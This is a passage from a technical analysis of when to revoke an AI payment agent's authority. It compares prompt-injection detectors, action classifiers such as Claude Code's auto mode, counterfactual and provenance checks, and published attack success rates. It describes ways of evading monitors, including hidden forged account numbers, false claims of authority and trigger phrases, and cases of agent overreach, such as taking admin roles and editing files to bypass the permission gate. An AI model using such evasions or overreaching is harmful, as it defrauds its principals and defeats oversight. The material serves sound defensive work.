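The method has had mixed results on agents. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested it against attacks that spread weak instructions over many steps. It helped in a test with only four attacked runs, where the underlying detector already scored attacked steps slightly higher than healthy ones. It failed where attacked and healthy steps scored alike, because there was no difference to add up.

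*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to measurements of how far each step of an agent's run departed from what healthy runs would predict, with a threshold also set from healthy runs. When Dubey moved the monitor to an agent built on a different model without recalibrating it, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. On an outside collection of failed runs, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of the failures. If the false alarm rate there really was 5%, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was worthless as evidence. Dubey attributes the low detection rate to how quickly the failures ended, since 61% were over within three steps of onset, before the cumulative sum could build up.

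### Five further tests of a signal

A signal with an excellent likelihood ratio can still be a poor reason to revoke if it arrives too late or an attacker controls when it appears. Five questions help find such problems.

1. Does the signal come before the harm? A stationer's complaint that its $640 never arrived is good evidence that a payment went astray, but by then the money has gone. L counts only what revocation can still save, so a late signal has to be more certain. With $10 left to save and an interruption costing $50, the threshold is 83%.

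2. Can an outsider provoke it at will? If planted text can set off the alarm, anyone who can send the company an invoice can stop its payments. A false alarm rate measured when nobody was trying to cause false alarms doesn't cover this. Frequent false alarms may also help a real attack later, if people are still involved. Axelsson cites old advice to intruders to strike while a building is in normal use, when the guards are accustomed to alarms that mean nothing.

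3. Can the agent suppress it? A manipulated agent may be writing the explanation or the log that the detector reads. Zabolotnii cites a monitor whose risk score for a harmful action fell below the alarm threshold in some runs after someone added a false claim of authority to the text it was scoring. The bank's own list of payments is safer, since the agent can't edit it. This affects how to read silence as well. In the opening example, a quiet detector cuts the odds of a compromise about tenfold, but it deserves no such weight if the attacker can keep it quiet.

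4. Does it identify which delegation to withdraw? When a converter returns a false account number and the invoice agent pays it, the payment record points to the wrong agent. Tracing a failure to its source is hard even with the whole run available. Dubey cites a study in which automated methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. If an alarm shows only that something went wrong somewhere along the chain, the company may have to suspend every agent in it, which raises C.

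5. Can someone check it afterwards? Anyone can compare a refused $1,400 payment with the $1,000 limit, whereas a classifier's score of 0.87 gives a reviewer little to examine. Zabolotnii would have the system record which condition failed, so that a reviewer can at least start there. Checking alarms is also how a company learns its own false alarm rate, and that takes more cases than one might expect. Dubey tested a program that recalculates an agent's stated totals from the tool results it received, and found no false alarms in 127 healthy runs. That is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 2.3% per run. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 healthy runs without a single false alarm.

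## Detecting injected instructions in what the agent reads

Injected text can't do harm until it reaches the agent, so the authorising system can check each e-mail, scan or web page for it before the agent reads it. Detecting it at this point gives the earliest available signal of manipulation, before the agent has proposed a payment and long before a supplier complains.

### How input detectors work

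The simplest kind of detector is a text classifier, a program trained on clean and contaminated examples to tell them apart. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, built a small one as a baseline for their own method. They took 500 clean news items and made 500 contaminated ones by adding injected instructions, then converted all 1,000 into lists of numbers and trained a small neural network to label them. Because such a classifier learns what the injections in its training set looked like, it may flag a harmless letter with similar wording or miss an unfamiliar attack.

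A second method is to have another language model check the text for injected instructions. This needs no training examples, and the model can take context into account, for instance to recognize that an article quotes an attack to explain it. But the second model also has to read the injected instructions, so it may follow them.

Known-answer detection makes use of that weakness. The detector picks a random secret, say seven characters long, and tells a language model to repeat the secret once while ignoring the text that follows. Then it appends the supplier's invoice. If the secret is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed something in the invoice instead. In symbols, the detector reports contamination when

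k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where k is the secret, s the instruction to repeat it, x the invoice, and g the model's output for the two joined together.

An ordinary model isn't ideal for this job, because it may resist the injection and repeat the secret anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detecting model to be more gullible than usual. The training alternates between two steps. Let D(x) measure how far the detector's output is from the secret when it reads x, and let A(x) measure how far the agent's own model is from doing what the attacker wants. A simulated attacker looks for contaminated text x that makes this sum small:

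D(x) + α·A(x)

Text like that would fool the agent while the detector went on repeating the secret. The trainer then adjusts the detector to make the following small:

β·D(clean text) − D(x)

The detector thus learns to lose the secret when it reads the attacker's latest text and keep it when it reads harmless text. The constants α and β set the weight of each aim.

Activation probes look for injected instructions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, instead of in the text. TaskTracker, an early example from *Get my drift?* (2024), records the activations once after the model has read the user's task and again after it has read the whole input, including any documents. A trained probe then checks the difference between the two recordings for signs that the documents added another task. TaskTracker's designers first used a special prompt to draw the model's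 attention to instructions, but found that it may not be necessary. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't read the activations, so the provider would have to run the probe.

A probe comes closer than a text classifier to detecting the change of plan that precedes a manipulated action. But a model can recognize an instruction without following it, and its activations presumably change then too.

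### Missed attacks and harmless instructions

Liu and colleagues tested their detector, DataSentinel, on 35,700 contaminated samples from seven text-processing tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model raised false alarms on up to 10% of clean samples for some tasks and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks. DataSentinel had a false alarm rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of any type of attack.

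These results are good, but they come from short texts, not from agents at work. The tests used 100 clean samples for each task, 700 in total. Even if none of these had set off the detector, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, which would add up quickly over a long session.

DataSentinel also works less well when the attacker and the principal want the agent to perform the same task. This is a serious gap for an agent that pays invoices, because a forger only has to change the account number on an invoice the agent is already about to pay. He may be able to do that without writing anything that looks like an instruction.

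Detectors can also flag harmless text that resembles instructions. Business mail often contains such text, such as "please use our new address from now on". How often this error occurs depends heavily on the detector. ProtectAI v2 flagged harmless AgentDojo outputs about fifty times as often as the larger Prompt Guard 2, though this comparison doesn't show whether Prompt Guard 2 catches as many attacks.

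Anthropic runs detectors of this kind in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives attack success rates with and without these detectors. Dividing the rate with detectors by the rate without them gives a rough miss rate for attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded often enough for this ratio to be meaningful. The detectors missed 24–30% of such attacks in coding tests and 60–72% when the model was operating a graphical interface. The published results don't include a false alarm rate, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

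Attackers who adapt to a published detector can generally defeat it (Nasr et al., *The attacker moves second*, 2025).

### How common injections are on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers first looked for common injection phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The researchers then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage seemed out of place in its document, and people reviewed the results.

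Some of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others told assistants to recommend a business, add useful context to summaries, or stay away. The researchers also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners and used none of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published.

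Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no figure for injections per million pages, so the study lacks the base rate that a company would need. The archive also leaves out most social media, and because it holds only web pages, it can't be used to measure how many injections arrive by e-mail. An invoice agent may face attacks more often than they occur on random web pages, because someone who can get it to make a payment has more to gain.

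The categories also matter for revocation, because a detector can correctly flag an injected instruction that was written without any intent to harm. For example, a site owner who asks assistants to mention a correction has no authority over the agent, so his text is an injection, but it is hardly a reason to stop the agent's work.

### How often exposure becomes manipulation

When a detector correctly flags hostile text, it shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed. How much this raises the probability that the agent was manipulated depends on how often such attacks succeed against the agent's model.

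Developers' system cards for new models give some idea. The Claude Opus 5 results below are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its internal test uses an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play and describes in *GPT-Red* (2026).

| Model and test | Conditions | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
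|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 28 scenarios; 1,130 attacks that worked well across models | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 attempts per scenario; attacker optimised on earlier models | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 attempts per scenario; attacker optimised on the test cases | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, web browser | 10 attempts per scenario; the model always sees the attack | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios |
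| Astra, internal test | Attacks in third-party content by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% | Not reported |
| Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 attacks; safeguards on | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The two Gray Swan results don't allow a fair comparison of the models because the sets of attacks and the safeguards differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, performing similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. However, it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

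In every test that reported a per-attempt success rate, at least 96% of injection attempts failed. A company using one of these models should therefore treat a correctly detected injection as weak evidence that the agent was manipulated.

The browser test is probably the best guide to what happens after a model sees an attack. In other tests, an attempt may fail because the agent never opened the page containing the attack, which makes the model look more resistant than it is. Anthropic chose the browser environments so that the model always saw the attack, and used a program to check whether the attack worked. For the same reason, an earlier Anthropic test of Opus 4.5 counted only the attacks that the model encountered.

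Even so, 3.7% is an average over scenarios with very different success rates. It corresponds to about 48 successes in 1,290 attempts, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, the attacks worked about 43% of the time. Nobody at the company would know in advance which kind of scenario an incoming invoice resembled.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. In the same browser test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, so a company that kept an older model could underestimate the success rate by a factor of eight if it used the figure for Opus 5. The average for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was 3.77% in OpenAI's test of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in production. Professional attackers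 wrote or selected many of the attacks in these tests, whereas most of the injections Google found were crude.

An experiment by OpenAI shows more directly that an agent can read injected instructions without following them. The agent was given a browsing task but had no internet connection. It could reach a simulated message board, which OpenAI had filled with instructions such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and took none of the forbidden actions OpenAI checked for. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the instructions 52% of the time.

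A system that revoked authority when an agent found the board would have received the same signal from both models and stopped nearly every run. This would have prevented a lot of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol but apparently none by Astra. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so neither rate describes ordinary work.

### Discarding the text or narrowing authority

If the detector flags the invoice before it reaches the agent's model, the runtime can withhold the invoice and send it to the manager. Nothing from the invoice has entered the agent's context, so revoking the agent's authority would protect the company only against other injections that the detector had missed. If the alarm was false, the company has delayed one bill and the agent can go on with the rest.

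Discarding flagged text isn't enough if the agent has already read it, perhaps because the detector runs alongside the model to save time. A plan or summary the agent based on the text may remain. The company could start a new session with the same permissions, but sometimes the agent is halfway through a job that can't easily be restarted. In that case, exposure to the text alone can justify narrowing the agent's authority, depending on what the agent can do. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf.

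The threshold from the previous section, C / (C + L), shows how this might work for an agent that could lose $1,000 in a single payment, assuming the detector's alarm is certainly right.

- Suspending the session costs $50, so the threshold is 4.8%. With the 3.7% browser rate for Opus 5, exposure doesn't quite justify it. With the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8, it easily does.
- Having the manager confirm the next payment costs perhaps $2, so the threshold is 0.2%. Exposure justifies this for either model.

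Real alarms are less certain. If only 7% are right, Shire and Kim's figure for a setting where attacks are rare, the probability of manipulation after an alarm is about 0.26% for Opus 5 and 2.2% for Opus 4.8. Confirmation is still worth its $2 cost, though barely for Opus 5, and suspension isn't worth its $50 cost for either model. These dollar amounts are invented, but a cheap restriction will often be worth using when an expensive one isn't.

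Some agents have to read hostile text as part of their job. An agent that sorts suspected phishing e-mails would be useless if the runtime discarded everything suspicious. Because the company knows about this exposure in advance, it can deploy the agent without the ability to make payments or send e-mail outside the company.

Repeated detections from one source also call for more than discarding each e-mail. With Anthropic's detectors on, a single attempt against Opus 5 in the coding tests succeeded 0.18% of the time, but when each scenario was attacked 200 times, at least one attempt succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Ten flagged invoices from the same sender suggest a persistent attacker, and an eleventh may have got past the detector. The sensible first step is to hold all mail from that sender and check any payment the agent has already made because of it.

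### Switching an agent off by e-mail

If a company revoked an agent's authority every time its detector flagged an injection, anyone able to email the agent could switch it off. The sender would only have to set off the detector, which is much easier than fooling the model, since pasting a well-known injection phrase into a message would probably be enough. A detector that missed fewer attacks would let the sender do this more reliably.

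The DataSentinel experiments include availability attacks, in which the injected text tells the model to apologise and say that it can't finish the task. Liu and colleagues report a miss rate of zero for these attacks. But if a company's software revoked an agent's authority as soon as the detector fired, the agent would stop working even if the agent's model would have ignored the text, and the attacker would get the result they wanted.

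People have reasons to stop other people's agents. A competitor might want a company's orders to go unfilled, and a debtor might want the company's payment reminders to go unsent. Google found many websites with instructions for AI systems to stay away, and one designed to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. These tactics were meant to keep agents off the sites rather than to provoke a revocation, but provoking one would take about the same effort.

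Automatic revocation may well be right for one alarm at an agent that controls a great deal of money, since a short outage is better than a theft. The argument is less convincing once attackers know the rule. A hundred e-mails written only to trigger the detector, each suspending a $50 session, would cost the company $5,000 and the sender almost nothing. They would also lower the share of alarms that accompany real manipulation, making each alarm weaker evidence of it.

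Blocking the sender helps against a careless attacker, but a more careful one can easily switch to a new address. If someone forges the stationer's address and sends a trigger phrase, blocking that address may also stop the company from reading the stationer's genuine invoices.

A better reply is to limit what each message can interrupt. If the agent handles each invoice in a separate session and a revocation covers only that session, an attacker who plants instructions in his invoice mostly prevents its payment. This works for invoices because an agent can process them one at a time, but a single planted message could still interrupt the whole task when an agent has to summarise an inbox.

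The company could also wait to revoke anything further until it has a second signal that the sender can't produce just by writing text, such as the agent trying to pay an unfamiliar account. The sender could still trigger that signal by successfully manipulating the agent, but then the revocation would be justified. Anthropic's auto mode combines evidence in a similar way, but it blocks individual tool calls rather than revoking authority. It pairs the input detectors with a classifier that judges outgoing tool calls, and Anthropic reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with both in place. The test doesn't show how much of that protection came from the classifier.

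## Checking the agent's actions against its task

An injected instruction does harm only by changing what the agent does. The authorising system can therefore also look for manipulation by checking whether each of the agent's tool calls fits the principal's request. An attack that the model ignores leads to no unusual call, so it causes no alarm. The same check can catch an agent that exceeds its scope without any attacker.

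The $900 payment is a hard test for such a check, because everything about the call fits the manager's request except the account number, which came from hidden text in the invoice.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can check whether the agent's behaviour matches the user's request. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental judge of this kind, AlignmentCheck, which is part of a set of open-source safeguards from Meta. It reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. In the paper's example, a travel-planning agent reads a review site with a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to a stranger's server. AlignmentCheck should raise the alarm when the agent starts summarising the chat, since that has nothing to do with planning a trip. The run then stops before the agent sends anything.

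In its designers' tests, AlignmentCheck caught more than 80% of hijacked runs and raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of at least 20. But it relies partly on an explanation written by the agent it is checking. If the invoice agent writes "the supplier has a new account, so I'll use that one", AlignmentCheck may well raise no alarm, because an honest clerk would write the same thing.

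The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes all tool outputs so injected text in a document never reaches it directly. Adding this material back also made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

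If the company used a classifier like this for payments, it would receive the manager's instruction and the call to pay $900 to an account, but not the invoice or the supplier's record. It therefore couldn't distinguish the forger's account from the right one. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, noting that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up.

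Under auto mode's instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would block every invoice payment, because the manager never named an account number. A looser reading would allow both the $640 payment to the stationer and the $900 payment to the forger.

Overreach is often easier for this kind of judge to detect, because it may be visible in the call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control, which the classifier blocked. The classifier would have a similar chance of blocking an invoice agent that tried to raise its own payment limit, since its rules forbid changing the agent's own permissions.

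A call can also match the request exactly and still do damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a certain tool, which also overwrote the source code. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the judge what changed. With this evidence, the judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost $0.019 per task, compared with 3.3 seconds and $0.017 without it. A company can't test a bank transfer so easily, and a test would show only that $900 had reached the account named in the call.

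### Auto mode's error rates

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without consulting the classifier, because those calls can't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually undo with version control. The classifier judges most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

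Anthropic tested this two-stage check on 10,000 real tool calls made during its employees' work. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data.

For overeager actions, a first-stage flag has a likelihood ratio of about 11 and a second-stage block has one of about 210, so a block is much stronger evidence. The miss rate is less certain than the false alarm rate because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which about nine (17%) were missed. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

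In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting the project's history. An invoice agent raises the same problem, since a user who says "pay the supplier" has agreed to a payment but not to a change in the account that receives it.

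Human reviewers may do worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

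This is good evidence that people stop reading routine prompts. It's weaker evidence about a manager approving a payment from her own company's account, because the testers worked in a mock environment and had nothing to lose. The study also gives no false alarm rate for either side on these prompts, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so how often people object depends heavily on what they are reviewing.

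Anthropic also had the AI safety company Apollo Research test the classifier by inserting synthetic dangerous actions into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing.

Tests of prompt injection show little about how much protection auto mode adds to Claude, because the attacks almost never worked without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The same tests are more informative about a comparable mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6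 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated that mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, said he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### A harder test of the same classifier

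Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich have independently tested auto mode for overreach, but not for injection. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They placed permitted targets beside forbidden ones. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, which belonged to someone else.

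The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8%.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual program for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. But the classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions that reached it.

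| Test | Missed | False alarms per action | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 6.6% of 52 | 8.5% | about 11 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% of 52 | 0.4% | about 210 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% | about 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% | about 1 |

In the stress test, auto mode blocked safe actions slightly more often than unsafe ones, so a denial was not evidence that an action was unsafe.

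Ji and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict Anthropic's. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 calls were presumably routine and clearly safe, whereas even the safe actions in the stress test looked much like unsafe ones. The test also used a single model, artificial tasks and the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic later changed. Another Claude model labelled which actions were unsafe, although a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of the 50 actions reviewed.

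For the $900 payment, the stress test is probably the better guide. A forged payment has the same supplier, amount and order number as an honest one, so the two are about as similar as an attacker could make them. The classifier also missed a larger share of cases when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%), though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to actions that look sweeping instead of working out whether each target is permitted, and one payment to one account doesn't look sweeping.

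### Running the agent again without its task

The second method is a counterfactual test, which compares what the agent did with what it would have done under a different instruction. It doesn't rely on a model's judgment. If the manager's request led the agent to make a payment, the agent should not make that payment when the request is removed. If the invoice led to it, the agent may still make the payment.

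Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this idea into a detector. Let T be the user's task, A the agent's earlier actions and O the tool outputs it has read. After a successful injection, they expect that

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O)

In other words, the outputs alone largely determine what the agent does next. MELON tests this at every step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual, but the runtime doesn't carry it out yet.
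2. A second copy of the agent receives all the tool outputs so far, but in place of the user's task it gets a neutral request to summarise them and follow any instructions they contain.
3. MELON adds any tool calls from the masked run to a list, which it keeps for the rest of the session. The real agent may finish some of the user's work before it obeys an injection, so the matching calls may come at different steps.
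4. MELON converts the real call and the listed calls into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and stops the run if any pair has a similarity above 0.8.

For payments, the comparison covers the recipient and the amount. A tool call in the masked run alone doesn't raise an alarm, because it may come from an injection that the agent ignored in the original run. MELON therefore looks for injections that changed the agent's actions, while an input detector can only find that the agent was exposed to one. It usually won't detect plain overreach, because an overeager agent is still acting on the user's task and should stop when that task is removed.

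Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three older models. The most effective attack on GPT-4o succeeded 51.03% of the time without a defence and 0.95% with MELON. The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model, but it adds less delay because both runs can happen at once. MELON also interrupts legitimate tasks. It raised false alarms on 9 of 97 tasks (9.3%) with no attack present, and the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 80% to 68%.

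One of those false alarms came from a task that closely resembles the invoice agent's. A user asked an agent to pay a bill for a $98.70 car rental, and the bill asked for a transfer to a printed account number. The masked agent read the bill, followed its instructions and made the same payment. Zhu and colleagues argue that alarms like this are justified, because the user has told the agent to carry out unverified instructions from outside. That's a fair warning for system designers, but a company that wants its bills paid can't treat every bill with payment instructions as an attack.

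Whether MELON flags the $900 payment therefore depends on the invoice's wording. If the invoice contains a request for payment, the masked agent may well pay the forger, in which case MELON flags the payment. It would also flag payment of an honest invoice with the same request. If the hidden text is only "when paying this invoice, use the following account", the masked agent has no instruction to pay anything, so MELON probably doesn't flag the payment. A forger who knows about MELON would choose the second wording.

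MELON also checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 73% succeeded through the agent's written reply. The converter that returns a false account number also does its harm through its reply, so running MELON on it wouldn't help.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. It proposes running n different masking prompts and averaging their similarity scores. If healthy runs score μ on average and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

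exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 prompts, an average of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives e⁻⁸, or about 0.03% (the paper prints 0.018%). But it assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't when a hundred copies of one model read the same invoice. Running a hundred copies would also take a hundred times as much compute as one masked run.

### Tracing where the account number came from

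Provenance tracking deals with the $900 payment more directly. The authorising system labels each piece of data with its source, and the labels follow the data through every later step. Before a sensitive call, the enforcement point checks the labels on the call's arguments. If the company requires account numbers to come from its own supplier records, this payment fails the check because the number came from an e-mail attachment, however the hidden text is worded or disguised.

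Keeping the labels accurate is the hard part, because once a model has read an invoice, any of its outputs might depend on the invoice. The cautious rule is to label a result untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted. In an ordinary agent, this rule soon labels everything untrusted, including the stationer's $640.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out before either model reads an invoice. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and extracts values such as the amount. Ordinary software then runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and checks each tool call against the company's rules before making it.

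For the invoice agent, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the order, look up the supplier's account and pay the amount if it matches. The hidden text can't change this plan, because the planning model never reads it. At worst, it makes the second model report a wrong value. If the plan takes the account number from the supplier records, the forger gains nothing. If it takes the number from the invoice, the label shows where the number came from and the payment fails the check.

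*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps the usual loop in which the agent decides each step after seeing the last result. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the model reads one, its later decisions become untrusted too, and the rules can forbid it from making a payment. FIDES also labels confidential data, so the same mechanism can stop the agent from sending the order database to a stranger.

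Both systems distinguish between an argument that came from untrusted text and a choice that depended on that text. An instruction in the text to pay an overdue balance of $940 affects the choice to pay, even if the account number is genuine. But an honest invoice also affects that choice, so the company has to write rules for when untrusted text may prompt a payment, for instance when an open order matches the amount. Such rules take work to write for every tool. A plan made in advance also suits predictable jobs better than a request such as "do whatever this e-mail asks".

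Most false alarms would come from suppliers that really have changed banks. Suppose 1% of honest invoices come from such suppliers, one invoice in 1,000 carries a forged account, and the check catches every forgery. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and about 9% of alarms are real. A phone call to the supplier settles most of these cases with little effort. If the company's procedure is to pay whatever account is printed on the invoice, the rule would flag every payment and couldn't distinguish forged invoices from honest ones.

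The alarm doesn't prove manipulation, because the check also fails if a fraudster prints a false account on the invoice and the agent believes it. But the alarm does identify the document involved, which a reviewer can check afterwards. This helps when the converter has passed on a false number, if the label survives the hand-over between agents. Overreach with trusted data doesn't show in the labels, so an agent that deletes the wrong files on its own initiative could pass every provenance check.

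Accurate labels require a system that records sources as it runs. A detector that has to infer the sources afterwards may do much worse. The one in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, for example, raised many false alarms.

### Blocking a payment or ending a delegation

A check can be accurate enough to justify blocking a payment but not ending a delegation. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's tests, about 17% of its denials are correct. Suppose a wrong denial costs the company $1 in delay and a correct one saves $900. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.1% of denials are correct, and 17% is well above that threshold.

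Suspending the session costs $50 and, once the payment has been blocked, saves much less than $900. What remains at risk is a later attempt that the classifier might miss. If the agent would try the same payment once more, with a 17% chance of success, the expected loss is $153. The threshold for suspending the session is therefore

50 / (50 + 153) ≈ 25%

and a single denial falls short of it. With the error rates from the stress test, a denial would leave the probability at about 0.1%, which is no reason to suspend anything.

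False alarms also add up over a session, and Anthropic designed auto mode with this in mind. When auto mode denies an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry, whereas ending the session each time would be a serious problem for long tasks.

A rule that revoked authority after one denial would have stopped roughly 10% of one team's sessions at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the team found at least one denial in that share of its session transcripts since mid-May. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive, but the team didn't report how many of the denials were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call,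 about 10% of sessions with only 26 calls would include a denial even if none of the actions were dangerous.

MELON stops the whole run when it finds a match, so it doesn't make this distinction. If the fall in successful attacks on GPT-4o is a fair measure of how many attacks MELON catches, an alarm is about 11 times as likely in a manipulated session as in a normal one. If one session in 1,000 is manipulated, about 1% of alarms would be real. Stopping a session to save $900 is worthwhile only if the probability of manipulation is at least about 5%, so the company would do better to hold the one payment and let the agent continue.

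### When the agent keeps trying

Auto mode stops the agent and refers the matter to a person after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process instead. In ordinary use, Anthropic now describes the result as a return to manual approval, which narrows the agent's authority without withdrawing it. In scheduled runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent waits until someone opens the session and answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

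Three denials in a row are weaker evidence than they would be if false alarms were independent, because a healthy agent usually retries after a wrong denial, and a classifier that misread the request once may misread it again. With independent false alarms at a rate of 0.4%, a healthy session of 100 calls would have about one chance in 160,000 of producing three in a row. If the classifier instead blocks half of the retries that follow a false alarm, about one healthy session in ten would reach three in a row. If it blocks a tenth of them, about 0.4% of healthy sessions would. Neither of these blocking rates for retries comes from a measurement, but in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the agent responded to blocked restart commands by retrying them one at a time, which added to the count of false alarms.

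A healthy agent is unlikely to reach a limit of 20 total denials in a short session. But at the same denial rate, a healthy session of 5,000 calls would produce about 20, so reaching the limit is weak evidence of a problem in an agent that works for days.

Waiting for a third denial is also risky when one successful payment is enough to cause harm. If the classifier has an 83% chance of catching each harmful call, independent of the others, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

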